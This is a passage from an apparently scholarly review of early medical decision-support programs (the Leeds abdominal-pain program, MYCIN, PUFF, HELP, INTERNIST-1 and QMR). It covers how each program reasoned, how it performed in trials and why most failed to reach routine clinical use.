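The program's proportions came from the patients in its database, but other hospitals saw a different mix. Hasman points out that local referral habits change how common each disease is among a hospital's patients. If only 10% of patients at a second hospital had appendicitis, instead of the 40% in the worked example, the same three findings would mean a 54% chance of appendicitis, but a program using the first hospital's figures would still report 87.5%. Real differences were about this large, with appendicitis accounting for 28% of patients in the 1971 trial and 6% in a later trial in London.

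By 1986 the program used records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. A larger database makes each proportion more precise, but an average over 13 countries may not fit any one hospital.

Doctors also recorded the same signs differently. If doctors at the second hospital recorded rebound tenderness in half of their patients with non-specific pain, rather than a fifth, patients with the three findings would have a 74% chance of appendicitis, even with the original mix of diseases. The program would again report 87.5%. Hasman warns that differences like this can make a program dangerous and that doctors at each new site needed training before they could use it well. Experience may also have mattered, as Adams and colleagues note that the original study had relied on registrars, whereas theirs involved more junior doctors.

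Some of the fall probably reflects who did the testing. Liu and colleagues combined 30 studies of tools for acute abdominal pain, using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone with the disease divided by the odds that it flags someone without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool where its developers had built it as when they tested it elsewhere. With a drop that large, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity where it was built would have about 76% for each at another hospital. Developers who evaluated their own tools also reported ratios about three times as high as independent evaluators did. These two patterns overlap, so the studies don't show how large each effect is on its own.

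The Leeds program's accuracy varied as much as that of any of the tools. Its sensitivity and specificity for appendicitis each ranged from 53% to 99% across studies. Across all the studies that compared tools with unaided doctors, the tools gave fewer false alarms and perhaps missed more cases. In the four studies where independent evaluators tested a tool away from its original site, the tools did not clearly differ from doctors in either respect.

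The review also found evidence against the claim that fewer variables make a tool more reliable. The tools used between six and 36 variables, and the number had no detectable effect on accuracy. With only 30 studies, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but tools with six to ten variables apparently had no great advantage over the Leeds program, which used 36.

### Forms, feedback and a randomised trial

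Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, reviewed the earlier trials and criticised their design, bias and selective reporting. Sutton nonetheless accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced the program, and attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to the feedback doctors received on their results.

De Dombal's later work partly supports this. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared three kinds of help for inexperienced doctors in a study of 12,506 patients at two English hospitals. Forms with live computer advice did better than forms alone, and forms with a computer teaching package did at least as well as forms with live advice. The computer evidently helped, but doctors could get much the same benefit by learning from it beforehand.

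Liu and colleagues found only one randomised trial, published in 1992, which involved 40 doctors and 5,193 patients. They recalculated its results as follows.

| | No tool | Forms | Forms and program | Forms, program and monthly feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,610 | 1,598 | 986 | 999 |
| Appendicitis cases identified at first diagnosis | 28.4% | 42.4% | 47.9% | 45.6% |
| Patients admitted | 42.8% | 38.2% | 38.5% | 34.2% |
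| Patients with a burst appendix | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Patients with an unnecessary operation | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The difference in admissions was statistically significant, but the differences in burst appendices and unnecessary operations were not. Adding the program to the forms made almost no difference to admissions. However, the program had a limited chance to help because its output was ready before the doctor's diagnosis in only 39% of eligible cases.

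The trial is also weaker than it looks, because its "no tool" group seems to come from the baseline period, before the system arrived. Its counts almost exactly match those that Adams and colleagues gave for Whipps Cross Hospital in London. In both, 689 of 1,610 or 1,611 patients were admitted without the tools, and 1,332 of 3,583 with them. If the group does come from the baseline period, doctors were randomly assigned only among the three kinds of help, and the comparison with unaided doctors is the same before-and-after comparison as in the 1986 study. The comparison between forms alone and forms with the program is still useful, and it shows little extra benefit from the program.

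### What became of the program

Researchers continued to test the program widely. De Dombal (1990), in *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, referred to studies involving nearly 100,000 patients, and a European project included hospitals in 19 countries. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the program on trial in 1987, but only two still used it routinely after 12 months. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, interviewed managers, consultants and clerical staff in these districts and attributed the drop in use to a lack of support from consultants, negative attitudes among junior doctors and too little clerical help.

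The program was also slow. Hasman wrote in 1999 that it took five minutes per patient on a desktop computer, which adds up to well over an hour for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Hasman thought the problem was probably too specific to justify the effort. This fits poorly with the claim that doctors accept narrow tools more readily, since a tool that helps with one problem has to be useful enough on that problem alone to justify the time it takes.

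Doctors may also see no reason to consult a program when they already feel sure. Hasman cites a study of trainees treating fractures, who were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right in less than 60% of cases. Hasman's solution was to build such programs into the patient record, so they could use data staff had already entered.

By 2006, Liu and colleagues had described a version for handheld computers, but they estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer program. Simpler scores for appendicitis alone have lasted better. The Alvarado score, published in 1986, adds up points for eight findings, and a doctor can work it out by hand. Using it in other hospitals also caused problems. One study of a modified version found a specificity of only 30%, though only 23 of its patients did not have appendicitis. International surgical guidelines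 published in 2020 recommend two newer, similar scores, the Appendicitis Inflammatory Response score and the Adult Appendicitis Score.

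## MYCIN, PUFF and HELP: rule-based advice on one task

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began building in 1972, worked from rules supplied by infectious disease specialists, whereas the Leeds program took its figures from patients' records. It advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, first for bacteria in the blood (bacteraemia) and later for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. A doctor often has to start treatment a day or two before the laboratory identifies the organism, and so chooses drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous candidates. MYCIN was a narrow tool because it supported only that decision, although its closed list contained 120 organisms.

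### How MYCIN reasoned

As an expert system, MYCIN kept its if-then rules separate from the general program that applied them. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a rule that amounts to this:

> If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

Gram-negative bacteria lose the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain, aerobic bacteria grow in oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

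The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The specialist who supplied the rule chose it to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The facts of a case have certainty factors too. Suppose the laboratory is sure of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure that the organism is aerobic (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of the three, 0.6, and multiplied it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN combined the two:

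X + Y × (1 − X) = 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74

In MYCIN, certainty shrank along a chain of rules. If a conclusion with a certainty of 0.48 fed a rule with a certainty of 0.7, the result had a certainty of 0.34, and a further rule of 0.5 reduced that to 0.17. MYCIN treated a condition as unmet if its certainty was 0.2 or less, so a rule that depended on this last conclusion would not have applied.

The program decided what to ask by working backwards from its goal:

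1. To recommend treatment, it first had to establish whether any organism required treatment.
2. Under one rule, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease.
3. Under another, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. No rule could establish where the sample came from, so the program put that question to the doctor.

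If the doctor answered that a culture came from blood, which is normally sterile, MYCIN could conclude that the organism was probably significant and go on to identify it. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question.

The designers wanted specialists to be able to add rules one at a time, but even in this limited subject the rules affected one another through their certainty factors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account by the MYCIN team, describes eight or nine rules that together raised a conclusion to 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 lowered it to 0.199, just under the threshold, which cancelled all the evidence in its favour. The team changed the formula in about 1977, and the same case then scored about 0.99. Weak evidence could also add up to near certainty, as ten rules of 0.2 each give 0.89. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty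 Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them.

These flaws seem to have done little harm to MYCIN's advice, because the program only had to pick out a group of leading candidates for the drugs to cover. The team found that it hardly mattered whether a rule had a factor of 0.7 or 0.8, but accepted that the method might have failed if doctors had needed a single best diagnosis. This supports the case for narrow tools, since the designers could check a crude method against one decision and see that it was good enough. But the rules became harder to manage as they grew from 200 in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, reports that the difficulty of maintaining large collections of rules later disillusioned many developers.

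### The comparison with physicians

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a senior fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received was the tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one set came from a computer.

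| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

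MYCIN had the highest rating, but the best-rated Stanford specialist was only two ratings behind, at 62.5%. The prescribers differed significantly as a group, but this does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It appears to have prescribed about as well as they did. It was also selective. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients missed no organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

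The judges disagreed a good deal, so 65% does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The small number of cases is a more serious limitation. MYCIN missed no organism in ten cases, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Yu and colleagues report that MYCIN also did well on several hundred other cases, but they give no scores for them.

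### Brittleness

All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show how MYCIN would perform on patients without it. For meningitis, the program handled missing findings well. One patient had purpura, purple spots on the skin that suggest meningococcal infection. If the doctor had overlooked the spots, MYCIN would still have recommended the right treatment from the patient's age and spinal fluid.

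A rule-based program can fail abruptly and without warning outside its subject, a weakness known as brittleness. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's review of the project, describes how the computer scientist John McCarthy told the program that a male patient's sample was amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus. MYCIN accepted the answer and continued. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which the designers had added to prevent foolish questions, but evidently nothing connected that rule with the source of a sample. McCarthy was trying to make the program fail, but users with no medical training, including one of its developers, made similar errors by accident.

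This happens because the rules link findings to conclusions without the medical knowledge that explains the link. Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* gives the example of a patient with two diseases, one that raises the level of a substance in the blood and one that lowers it. The level may be normal, yet it would be odd to write a rule linking either disease to a normal level. Treatment has the same effect, since doctors often give drugs to correct such abnormalities.

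One remedy is for the program to reason from the body's mechanisms whenever a case is not simple, but it must then recognise such cases. ABEL, a later program that diagnosed disturbances of the blood's acidity and salts, had five levels of detail and was meant to use the deeper ones only when necessary. In practice, almost any unexpected finding sent it to the deepest level. Szolovits and Pauker considered the extra work tolerable in a narrow subject but too much in a wider one.

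A narrow tool can still be brittle. Most patients in a hospital fall outside its subject, and Rodríguez-González, Torres-Niño and colleagues (2012) note in *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* that specialised systems often cannot take account of symptoms they were not designed for. It is easy to state which patients a narrow tool covers, but someone still has to make sure it is used only for them. With MYCIN, the doctor using the program had to do this.

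### Why hospitals never used MYCIN

The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped developing the medical rules in 1978, before the meningitis results appeared. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. A consultation usually required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew as the team added rules. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building. Doctors could not enter the fact they thought most important until the program reached that question. MYCIN also needed expensive research computers, and after the first three years the team could get money only for its work on artificial intelligence.

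Its narrow scope made these problems worse. The team judged that MYCIN would not be cost-effective for "such narrow problem areas as meningitis and bacteremia". Few doctors see those illnesses often enough to justify learning a separate program for them. The doctors who saw them most worked in teaching hospitals, where they could telephone specialists and may not have needed or wanted MYCIN's help. The developers admitted that they had been naive to expect a proven need and a good program to be enough.

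Doctors' mistrust of computers probably mattered less. The team's survey had found that physicians would accept a program only if it could show its reasoning. MYCIN could do this, but only by showing the rules themselves. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules can be justified only by the knowledge of disease that their writers condensed into them, and MYCIN did not contain that knowledge.

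### PUFF and lung-function tests

PUFF used the same method as MYCIN to interpret lung-function tests, which measure, for example, how much air a patient's lungs hold and how fast the patient can blow it out. The Stanford team built PUFF with EMYCIN, a general program they had made by removing the medical rules from MYCIN so that developers could add rules on another subject.

MYCIN had to keep track of the patient, several samples, the organisms from each sample and the drugs given for each organism. PUFF, which one hospital used daily, reasoned about only one kind of object. By the early 1980s, PUFF also took its data directly from the instruments, so nobody had to answer 50 questions.

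PUFF and MYCIN used the same reasoning program, so that program cannot explain why PUFF entered daily use and MYCIN did not. The comparison does not show which of their other differences mattered. PUFF's task was simpler and easier to supply with data. Its users already expected a written interpretation with each test, while MYCIN's users had to interrupt their work to get advice.

### HELP: advice from the patient's record

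HELP (Health Evaluation through Logical Processes) is the information system of LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, Utah. It collects laboratory results, drug orders, nurses' notes and much else in one database, and its rules run on those data. In *Hospital-Based Decision Support*, Haug, Gardner and Evans, who were on the team that built HELP, describe three ways it gives advice. It can issue an alert when a worrying result arrives, comment on an order as a doctor or nurse enters it, or suggest a treatment when a doctor asks for one.

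Each tool does one job. The team cut a list of 60 possible laboratory alerts to the ten most important, such as a blood potassium below 2.7, which may have limited alert fatigue. The results that Haug and colleagues report include these:

| Tool | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory alerts | Warns staff of dangerous results | More appropriate treatment and shorter hospital stays for patients with abnormal sodium, potassium or glucose |
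| Blood orders | Compares each order with the hospital's criteria | Users left without ordering in 12.9% of sessions, about half of them probably because of the feedback |
| Hospital-acquired infections | Lists patients who may be infected | Found 90% of 155 confirmed cases, against 76% for infection control staff, in less than half the time |
| Drug reactions | Lists patients for a pharmacist to check | 401 reactions identified in a year, against nine by voluntary reporting the year before |

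The infection tool found more cases but also raised slightly more false alarms. About 23% of the patients it flagged had no such infection, compared with 19% of those the staff identified by hand. Infection control staff followed up each patient the tool listed, so a false alarm gave them an extra patient to check but did not by itself change anyone's treatment.

The hospital's work on antibiotics comes closest to MYCIN's task. Some patients receive antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, but staff often forgot them, gave them at the wrong time or continued them for too long. Over seven years of computer reminders, the share of these patients who received antibiotics appropriately rose from 40% to more than 99%, and the average course fell from 19 doses to 5.3. Antibiotics also fell from almost 25% of the hospital's drug spending to 13%, even though a growing share of patients received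 them. These figures compare the hospital with its own past, so other changes during those years may have contributed. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large rise in appropriate use to unrelated trends, especially as the reminders addressed the step staff had been missing.

Doctors can open a program called the antibiotic assistant for patients who may have an infection. It displays the patient's latest temperature, kidney function and allergies, and recommends drugs. Every month, the system analyses the hospital's records to work out which organisms are likely for each combination of six facts, such as the site of the infection, the patient's age and whether the infection began in the hospital. It also checks which antibiotics would probably work against them. Rules from specialists then correct the results, for example by restricting the drug amikacin to gram-negative organisms.

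The monthly update addresses a problem with the Leeds program, whose figures came from other hospitals' patients. The antibiotic assistant's figures come from the hospital where doctors use it, and they change as the local bacteria change. MYCIN's developers, by contrast, had to revise its rules by hand. However, a second hospital cannot simply copy the assistant's figures and needs enough records to calculate its own. Even in a large hospital, some combinations of the six facts will be rare, and the estimates for those patients will be less certain.

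### What reviews of trials found

Wyatt cites a 1998 review of 68 randomised trials of decision support. Of the 45 trials of advice on treatment or prevention, 33 (73%) showed a clear improvement in clinical practice, but only one of the five trials of diagnostic advice did. With so few diagnostic trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The review also doesn't directly compare narrow tools with broad ones, since a diagnostic tool can be narrow, as the Leeds program was. Wyatt explains the difference by lower demand for diagnostic advice. When researchers gave physicians online access to medical literature, 41% of their searches were about the choice of treatment and only 6% about diagnosis.

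Pusic and Ansermino's 2004 article, also called *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, describes another review that found a much smaller effect. The review covered 57 randomised trials and ten earlier reviews. Doctors or patients followed evidence-based recommendations 52% of the time without a computer system and 57% of the time with one. However, the reviewers excluded computer-generated reminders, which appear without anyone asking for them, so the result is weak evidence about tools like HELP's. It does suggest that supplying doctors with good evidence is not enough by itself.

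Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, cite another review in which expert diagnostic systems were less effective than preventive care reminders and prescribing advice. They attribute this largely to access, because most reminder and prescription systems were part of the electronic record, while the diagnostic programs still needed lengthy data entry.

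Their own study tested whether faster data entry would be enough. Junior doctors at four English children's units could consult Isabel, a broad diagnostic system, by typing a description of the child in ordinary words. The median session took 1 minute 38 seconds, far less than programs such as INTERNIST-1 had required. The doctors tried to open Isabel in 8.6% of their assessments, but the researchers had asked them to use it only when they were unsure, so this rate is not necessarily low. They saw its advice in only 177 of 595 attempts, mainly because of technical obstacles. Doctors at hospitals with more computers in the clinical area were most likely to use it.

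Even with good data and good timing, advice can't help if poor decisions are not the problem. Wyatt describes a system that advised on patients with chest pain in an emergency department but hardly improved their care, because the delays turned out to come mostly from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit.

### Narrow scope or automatic data

The claim that doctors accept narrow tools more readily can be checked against the programs in this and the previous section.

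| Program | What it advises on | Where its data come from | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds program | Seven causes of abdominal pain | A form that staff type in | Five of seven English districts dropped it within a year |
| MYCIN | Antibiotics for two kinds of infection | 50 to 60 typed answers | None |
| PUFF | Lung-function tests | The instruments | Daily at one hospital |
| HELP alerts and reminders | One matter each | The patient's record | Daily |
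| HELP history program | Diagnosis of lung diseases | About 49 questions to the patient | Research only |

The Leeds program and MYCIN were both narrow, but neither won regular users, so narrow scope was not enough. Every program in the table that reached daily use received its data automatically. The HELP history program came from the same hospital as the successful alerts and placed the correct disease on a list of five for 70% to 88% of patients, but it remained in research. Either its broader task or its need for new data from each patient could explain why. None of these cases shows what would have happened to a broad system with automatic data.

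Scope mattered indirectly, because it determined whether data could be entered automatically. A potassium alert needs one number that the laboratory has already stored. A program for general diagnosis needs the patient's history, which doctors mostly write as prose. Ramnarayan and colleagues identify the difficulty of converting such prose into coded data as the main obstacle to building diagnostic advice into the record.

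Few hospitals had made the investment that automatic data entry required, even for narrow tools. HELP took more than 20 years to develop. In the 1990s, Szolovits and Pauker considered the lack of usable clinical data perhaps the greatest limitation on decision support, and expected most practices to face the problem for at least another decade.

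## INTERNIST-1, QMR and other programs for general diagnosis

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh began building INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine, in the early 1970s. Jack Myers, a physician whom other doctors consulted on their hardest cases, supplied the medical knowledge, and the computer scientist Harry Pople designed the reasoning. The closed list grew to more than 500 diseases, and the program could diagnose several in the same patient. The Leeds program had only seven possible answers and was designed on the assumption that exactly one of them explained the patient's illness.

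### How INTERNIST-1 scored diseases

The knowledge base held a profile of each disease, which was mainly a list of the findings that can occur with it. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe three numbers that the program used:

- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests the disease.
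- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- Import, from 1 to 5, is how badly a finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease.

The team reviewed the literature and then chose these numbers by judgement, since exact figures seldom existed. The program converted them into points. These lines come from the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking:

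| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency | Points if present | Points if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 4 | +1 | −15 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 | +4 | −7 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen | 2 | 4 | +10 | −15 |
| History of chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 | +10 | −15 |
| Spider angiomata (small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin) | 2 | 3 | +10 | −7 |
| Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells) on biopsy | 3 | 3 | +20 | −7 |

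Fever shows why the program needed both evoking strength and frequency. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, so its absence is strong evidence against the disease, but so many other illnesses cause fever that its presence barely suggests the disease.

Suppose a patient has the first four findings but no spider angiomata, and nobody has done a biopsy. The four findings add 25 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, and the absence of angiomata subtracts 7. If the patient also has a swollen knee, with an import of 3, alcoholic hepatitis loses another 10 points because it doesn't explain the knee, which leaves it with a score of 8.

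The program scored every disease that could explain any of the findings, then identified those competing with the leader. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Two liver diseases that both explained the jaundice would compete, but a joint disease that explained the knee symptoms would not compete with them, since a patient with liver disease could have a joint disease as well. The program accepted the leading disease if it had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. Otherwise it asked questions to distinguish between them, and printed the candidates in order if it ran out of useful questions.

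After accepting a disease, the program set aside the findings it explained and started again on the rest. It gave a bonus to diseases linked to the one it had accepted. Alcoholic hepatitis can cause hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain due to liver failure, so accepting alcoholic hepatitis added 40 points to the score for hepatic encephalopathy.

In one published case from 1969, the program in effect turned one very broad problem into a series of narrow ones. The user entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent. The program first narrowed the choice to two liver diseases. After a few questions it accepted chronic active hepatitis, then a build-up of fluid in the abdomen caused by the hepatitis, and then hepatic encephalopathy.

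### What breadth cost

The scoring method replaced the team's first program, which reasoned from the causes of disease and looked for a single explanation of everything wrong with the patient. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) reports that the first program's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If the patient had two unrelated diseases, or a finding that no disease explained, the search did not converge on an answer. The team abandoned it after a year. A large part of the difficulty is allowing for several diseases at once, because 500 diseases can form 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million sets of three. The scoring method avoided those combinations by settling one disease at a time.

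The knowledge base took much longer to build than the program. By 1982 it had taken 15 person-years and contained about 3,550 findings and some 6,500 relations between them, for example that a patient with infrequent menstrual periods must be female. MYCIN, which lacked such a relation, accepted a sample of amniotic fluid from a man. The number of findings eventually reached about 5,000, and Miller estimates that building and maintaining the knowledge base took about 50 person-years in total.

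To add one disease, a contributor typically read 50 to 250 journal articles over two to four weeks of full-time work. The team accepted a finding only if two separate groups had reliably reported it in their own patients. A seminar led by Myers then checked the disease's profile, which contained 85 findings on average. Experts at seven sites who followed the same method later produced very similar profiles for one disease, so the results didn't depend only on Myers's judgement.

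The profiles also needed upkeep. Miller estimates that 1% to 3% of the known findings for a typical disease change each year, or about 500 to 1,500 changes a year for 600 diseases with 85 findings each. A change could also affect results for patients with other diseases, so the team reran a set of textbook cases every two or three years to check that the program still diagnosed them correctly.

This burden was large, but it didn't come from new rules interfering with old ones, the problem that critics of broad expert systems usually describe. INTERNIST-1 kept its facts about diseases apart from the program that reasoned with them. In *Diagnostic Support*, van Ginneken (1999) considers such a knowledge base easier to enlarge than MYCIN's mixture of facts and instructions, and notes that medical experts could maintain it with little help from programmers.

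A narrow tool isn't always easy to keep up to date. According to Miller, the signs of an untreated disease change over decades or centuries, while the best treatment may change within a few years. Miller also cites the Hepatitis Knowledge Base, a 1970s project, as a demonstration that very detailed knowledge is hard to keep current, even on one subject. A narrow tool that recommends drugs has fewer entries than INTERNIST-1 had, but each may need revising more often.

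Doctors usually needed 60 to 90 minutes to run a case through INTERNIST-1, because they had to translate the patient's record into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait for the result. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could use it.

### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case, an invited doctor reasons towards a diagnosis before a pathologist reveals the answer. The program received only the information available to that doctor. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

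| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 58% of the diagnoses, compared with 65% for the hospital's doctors and 81% for the discussants. The test included so few diagnoses that the program's true rate could be from about 43% to 72%, so it doesn't show whether the program was worse than the hospital's doctors. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use on patients.

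The team had also reviewed 42 cases for the test and rejected 23 that the program was certain to fail, because its knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, a patient with three major diagnoses would have a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of having all three covered. Van Ginneken points out that the user cannot tell whether the program has rejected a disease or could never have considered it. A doctor using the Leeds program could at least check its list of seven diseases.

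Several of the program's mistakes came from what it had no way to represent:

- Time: A patient with appendicitis may first have pain around the navel, then pain in the lower right abdomen and a fever within hours. Someone with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have had lower right pain and fever for a long time before any pain near the navel. Miller notes that the entries for these two patients would differ only in whether the pain was "acute" or "chronic".
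- Anatomy: In one case something was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program could not distinguish pressure from the pancreas from pressure from the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis.
- Severity: The program did not always recognise how severe a finding or disease was. Two of its failures had this cause, one of them involving a low level of potassium in the blood.

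Like INTERNIST-1, the Leeds program could not reason about time, but this mattered less because doctors used it only for pain that had begun within the past week. This limit removed some of the need for such reasoning.

The program's most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case it accepted a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. It could not withdraw a diagnosis after accepting it. Like the Leeds program, it also counted related findings twice, such as bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) in both the blood and the urine, which favoured the most common explanation.

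Pople began work on a successor, CADUCEUS, which was to reason about time, anatomy, severity and causes. It required far more detailed disease profiles, but published studies seldom recorded in any standard way how an illness developed over time. Myers, who had already spent a decade on the knowledge base, said he didn't have another century of work left in him. In 1984 the developers expected CADUCEUS to need another five to ten years before general release.

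### From the "Greek Oracle" to QMR

Miller and Myers reconsidered what doctors would want from a diagnostic program. INTERNIST-1 followed what Miller and Masarie called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor enters everything known about the patient and waits for a diagnosis. Miller objected that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. He argued that most are stuck on one part of the problem, and that an hour-long consultation that starts from nothing makes poor use of what they already know.

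In response, the team built Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which used INTERNIST-1's knowledge base and ran on an ordinary personal computer. A doctor could ask which findings best confirm a suspected disease, which diseases resemble gout, or what complications to look for in a patient with diabetes. QMR could also criticise the doctor's proposed diagnosis by listing the findings that fitted it and those that were missing. Answers took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

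QMR could suggest diseases from a handful of findings. For a patient with fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red blood cells, it produced 135 possibilities. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, ranked first.

QMR combined a broad knowledge base with narrow questions, and the doctor decided which question to ask. This made it faster but left more of the work to the user. When the team demonstrated QMR at meetings of the American College of Physicians, they found that doctors expected functions it didn't have and overlooked ones it did. A one-hour lecture was not enough to teach capable physicians to use it well, and they needed individual instruction while working on problems of their own. A company sold QMR from the early 1990s, but sales faltered, which Miller attributes to inadequate training. By 2010 it was no longer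 on sale.

### Tests of the broad programs

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, three other programs for internal medicine. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' rule, like the Leeds program, while DXplain and QMR scored the associations between findings and diseases. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases, all based on real patients.

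The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and no program was best on every measure. QMR ranked the correct diagnosis among its first five suggestions in 35% of cases. Only 19% to 37% of the diseases that the programs suggested were relevant. On average, each program missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts thought reasonable, but it also suggested about two diseases per case that the experts had not thought of and agreed were relevant. Kassirer's editorial in the same issue of the journal, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994), gave the programs a grade of C.

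A Canadian study published in 1999 tested QMR on patients who were not chosen for being hard to diagnose. The researchers reviewed the records of 1,144 consecutive patients on a medical ward in Calgary and included the 154 who had come in with a recent, undiagnosed illness and later received a proven diagnosis. Two physicians who were not experts in QMR separately entered what doctors had known when they referred each patient. The correct diagnosis was among QMR's first five suggestions in 62 cases (40%) for one physician and 56 (36%) for the other.

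QMR's knowledge base contained the correct disease for 89% of these patients, and excluding the other patients raised the two figures only to 45% and 41%. Missing diseases therefore explain a small part of the failures. Vague findings seem to explain more. For a woman with fever, nausea, muscle pain and lower abdominal pain, QMR listed more than 200 diseases and ranked the correct one, an abscess near the ovary, 156th. But it ranked the correct diagnosis first for a man with a chest wall mass, cough and hoarseness, who had a rare bacterial infection called thoracic actinomycosis.

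QMR's accuracy also depended heavily on the information users entered. In an earlier test on 27 published cases, the user entered all the final information, and QMR listed the correct disease among its first five suggestions in 93% of cases. Doctors rarely need a diagnostic program by the time they have that much information.

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested whether Iliad and QMR helped people diagnose difficult cases. Its 216 participants, from three US medical centres, were divided equally among senior physicians, residents and final-year medical students. Each worked through nine of 36 cases, first alone and then with one of the programs, listing possible diagnoses each time. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 39.5% of cases before participants used the program and 45.4% afterwards.

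That gain of about six percentage points is a net figure. Participants added the correct diagnosis after using the program in 232 cases and dropped it in 117. Those who already had the right answer thus lost it about 15% of the time, and those who lacked it found it about 20% of the time. No control group reconsidered the cases without a program, so a second look may account for some of the gain. Students benefited most. QMR helped more than Iliad, although it covered fewer diseases (623, compared with 920).

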